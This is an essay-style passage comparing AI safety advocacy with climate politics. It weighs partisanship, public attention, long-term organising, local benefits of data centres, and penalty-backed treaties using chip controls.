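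Others replied that the public was less concerned about AI than about climate change or nuclear war, and that countries kept producing fossil fuels and nuclear weapons despite that concern. They saw expert and official opinion as the real obstacle, and noted that President Obama's scientific advisers had set aside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* because it did not describe an immediate threat.

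Later events gave both sides some support. Polls now show large majorities for AI regulation, but federal law still does not require developers to prevent catastrophic harm. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a later forum post, describes the public and experts as opposing companies and governments, as in climate politics. This description is too simple for 2026, when the heads of some leading developers were asking for stricter rules and experts disagreed about whether anyone could control much more capable systems.

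### Did party politics block climate action?

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* treats the American climate debate as a warning. Citing the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, it says that half of the public became substantially more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence and expert opinion converged. The post concludes that forcefully presenting detailed arguments is the wrong way to win people over, and that campaigners must keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue.

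Critics say this argument generalises from one country. The main parties in many other countries accept the need for climate action, and emissions there have often fallen slowly too, so party conflict cannot be the only obstacle. Some add that the conflict hardly mattered in the end because clean energy became cheap.

Party conflict did not always prevent action. The Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, and Germany's anti-nuclear movement gained a great deal from having its own party. But party conflict made American climate law easier to reverse. When Republicans took power, few felt loyal to a law their party had opposed, even if it had brought factories to their districts.

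How much partisan division matters for AI depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI safe. Republicans have long governed Texas, yet it generates more wind power than any other state because wind is cheap there. Companies will likewise adopt safe AI under either party if it costs almost nothing extra. If it costs a lot, adoption will require a binding rule, and a rule that one party strongly opposes may not survive the next election.

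A short-lived law might still be more useful for AI than for climate change. Cutting emissions takes decades, whereas a four-year AI rule could cover much of the dangerous period if Amodei's forecasts are right. However, such a rule would be harder to pass. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act with a bare majority under a special procedure for budget bills. That procedure would not cover most safety rules, so they would need 60 Senate votes and therefore support from both parties.

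The complaint about generalising from the United States is also weaker for AI. The country emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries can cut most emissions without it. But American companies build most of the leading AI models, and a deadlock in Washington could leave them without binding limits even if every other government agreed on them.

AI divides American voters much less than climate change does, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. But Republican and Democratic voters also held broadly similar views of climate change in the 1990s, so the agreement on AI may not last. Democrats' attacks on data centres in the 2026 election may divide voters sooner if Republicans respond by defending the industry.

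### Does more attention help?

Campaigners usually assume that more public attention would help AI safety, because most voters already say they want strict rules. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that attention makes AI policy more volatile and less connected to the merits of each proposal.

He argues that the effects of AI are hard to trace. Voters may blame it for job losses that have other causes, but they are unlikely to notice when it helps develop a new medicine. Politicians then fit AI into their existing agendas. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of large corporations, now wants to pause AI, while Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, attacks the AI developers. He concludes that support for a law depends more on how voters feel about the economy, or about Sanders, than on how dangerous AI is.

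Leicht's main example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI safety campaigners helped interest them in the subject, but Leicht thinks the resulting bill is badly designed and has almost no chance of passing.

He accepts that some policies need public attention, such as large payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI. He also thinks attention works well for blocking policies. The opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree to oppose it. International treaties and safety rules for frontier models need precise drafting, so he would rather have companies and moderate reformers settle them while few voters are watching. He argues that companies have a reason to compromise because reformers who get nothing will rouse the public and may win a much harsher law.

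In the 2026 elections, voters restricted data centres rather than dangerous models, which supports Leicht's prediction about other agendas. Some readers of Grace's post had expected something similar from other possible allies. They argued that a privacy campaigner who thinks AI takeover is nonsense will ask for privacy rules, not limits on the largest models.

Quiet bargaining, however, has favoured industry. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but the governor removed the ban in later negotiations. Environmental campaigners such as Greg Wetstone also lost when an issue was technical or the parties negotiated in private, as Olson's theory would predict. Frontier safety law is usually both technical and negotiated in private.

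Leicht replies that AI reformers have money and the attention of policymakers, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry. Public First claimed to have spent more on the 2026 elections than Leading the Future, but its supporters include Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules it is asking for. Reformers who depend on Anthropic's support may hesitate to demand anything it dislikes.

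*Notes from the other existential risk* comes close to the opposite conclusion. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system, all at once. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to proportionate action. According to the essay, things began to change when groups beyond climate scientists took up the cause, through school strikes, campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares and a lawsuit by elderly Swiss women. AI safety now has alarming incidents and plenty of policy proposals, but no broad movement.

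It is hard to tell how much the climate movement achieved, because clean energy was becoming much cheaper in the same years. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that rules can be drafted carefully while the public is paying attention, since expert panels worked out the details while the ozone hole alarmed the public. But those experts already knew of likely substitutes for CFCs. If the public suddenly demanded AI safety, policymakers would have a list of useful security measures, but no agreed test of whether a much more capable model was safe to release.

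Leicht describes raising salience as a gamble, and whether to take it depends on the odds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a quiet compromise would reliably reduce it to 9%. A public campaign might instead produce a strong law that reduces the risk to 4%, or fail and leave it at 10%. If the campaign has a one-in-five chance of success, the average risk is 8.8%, slightly better than the compromise. If the chance is one in ten, the average is 9.4%, which is worse. A campaign that produced a harmful law would be worse still, and that outcome is the one that worries Leicht.

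### Patience and preparation

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises campaigners to plan for the long term. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, and almost none of today's climate solutions were practical. Over the next decades, advocates built organisations, developed policies and got to know politicians and their staff. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2022, those groups could supply many of the policy details. The essay recommends building similar organisations for AI before anyone knows exactly which laws to ask for, and winning small victories in the meantime.

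The advice to wait patiently depends on there being enough time before AI causes serious harm. The essay assumed that the most serious risks were in the medium and long term, but Amodei warned in 2026 of a possible catastrophe within six to 12 months. The advice to prepare is useful in either case. German anti-nuclear campaigners already had a political party and a worked-out plan when the Fukushima accident happened, and the government acted within days.

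Climate campaigners also relied on clean technology eventually becoming cheaper than the alternatives. According to the same essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe AI. If so, no equivalent of cheap solar panels will make up for a weak policy, and governments may need to keep enforcing the rules indefinitely. But obstruction can help AI safety in a way that it no longer helps the climate, because delaying an AI model gives researchers more time, while delaying a wind farm usually means burning more fossil fuel.

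*Notes from the other existential risk* adds that climate campaigners neglected adaptation for years because they saw it as surrender. It urges AI campaigners to prepare society for harms that prevention fails to stop. Such preparation makes sense for cyberattacks, since hospitals and banks can improve their defences and restore their systems afterwards, but it offers much less protection against an AI that people can no longer control.

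The essay also criticizes how campaigners used the 1.5°C warming target. Many people came to see it as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that every further fraction of a degree still mattered. The 2023 essay agrees that most harms from AI will grow gradually, except at the point where AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, but if it exists, the kind of small improvements that are worthwhile for the climate might make no difference with AI.

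### Local benefits

The article in Resources draws a lesson for data centres from disputes over pipelines, wind farms and solar farms. People want a say in what companies build near them, and they resist big changes that bring them little benefit. A large solar project in Indiana faced strong opposition at first. It now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent, buys steel from local suppliers and lets animals graze beside the panels. Data centre developers could likewise hire locally and turn down large tax breaks. The article cites an estimate that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment.

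The comparison is close here because data centres and solar farms are both large installations that need local permission. But the lesson is about how to get data centres built, and it doesn't make the models inside them safer. Campaigners who want to slow AI down might prefer that developers ignore it.

The article also suggests taxing AI profits and investing the money in a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue. This comparison is weaker because an oil company has to pay tax where the oil is, while an AI company can move some of its profits to a country with lower taxes. Canada's experience also suggests that a fund would win little support for AI unless people could easily see what they received from it.

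### Treaties that are costly to leave

Some people who compare AI with climate change want any AI treaty to penalise countries that stay out or leave, as the Montreal Protocol did through trade restrictions. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, twice without facing a penalty under it. An AI treaty could instead deny non-members access to members' markets or to advanced chips.

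Chips make this more practical for AI than for carbon dioxide, because only a few companies can manufacture the best ones and customs officers can inspect shipments. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would be the hardest to pressure. The United States designs most of the leading chips, so other countries could not easily cut it off. It already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It could offer to lift those restrictions if China joined, but that would help China build more powerful AI, and Amodei wants to keep the restrictions in place during negotiations.

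*Notes from the other existential risk* is more hopeful about China and warns against assuming too early that it won't help reduce AI risks. Many climate campaigners once saw China as obstructing climate action, partly because it contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined.

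China had a commercial reason to make solar panels, however, because it could sell them. Restraint in developing AI would not create a comparable export industry. China's leaders would have to act mainly out of fear of losing control themselves, and they would need a way to check that American companies were slowing down too.
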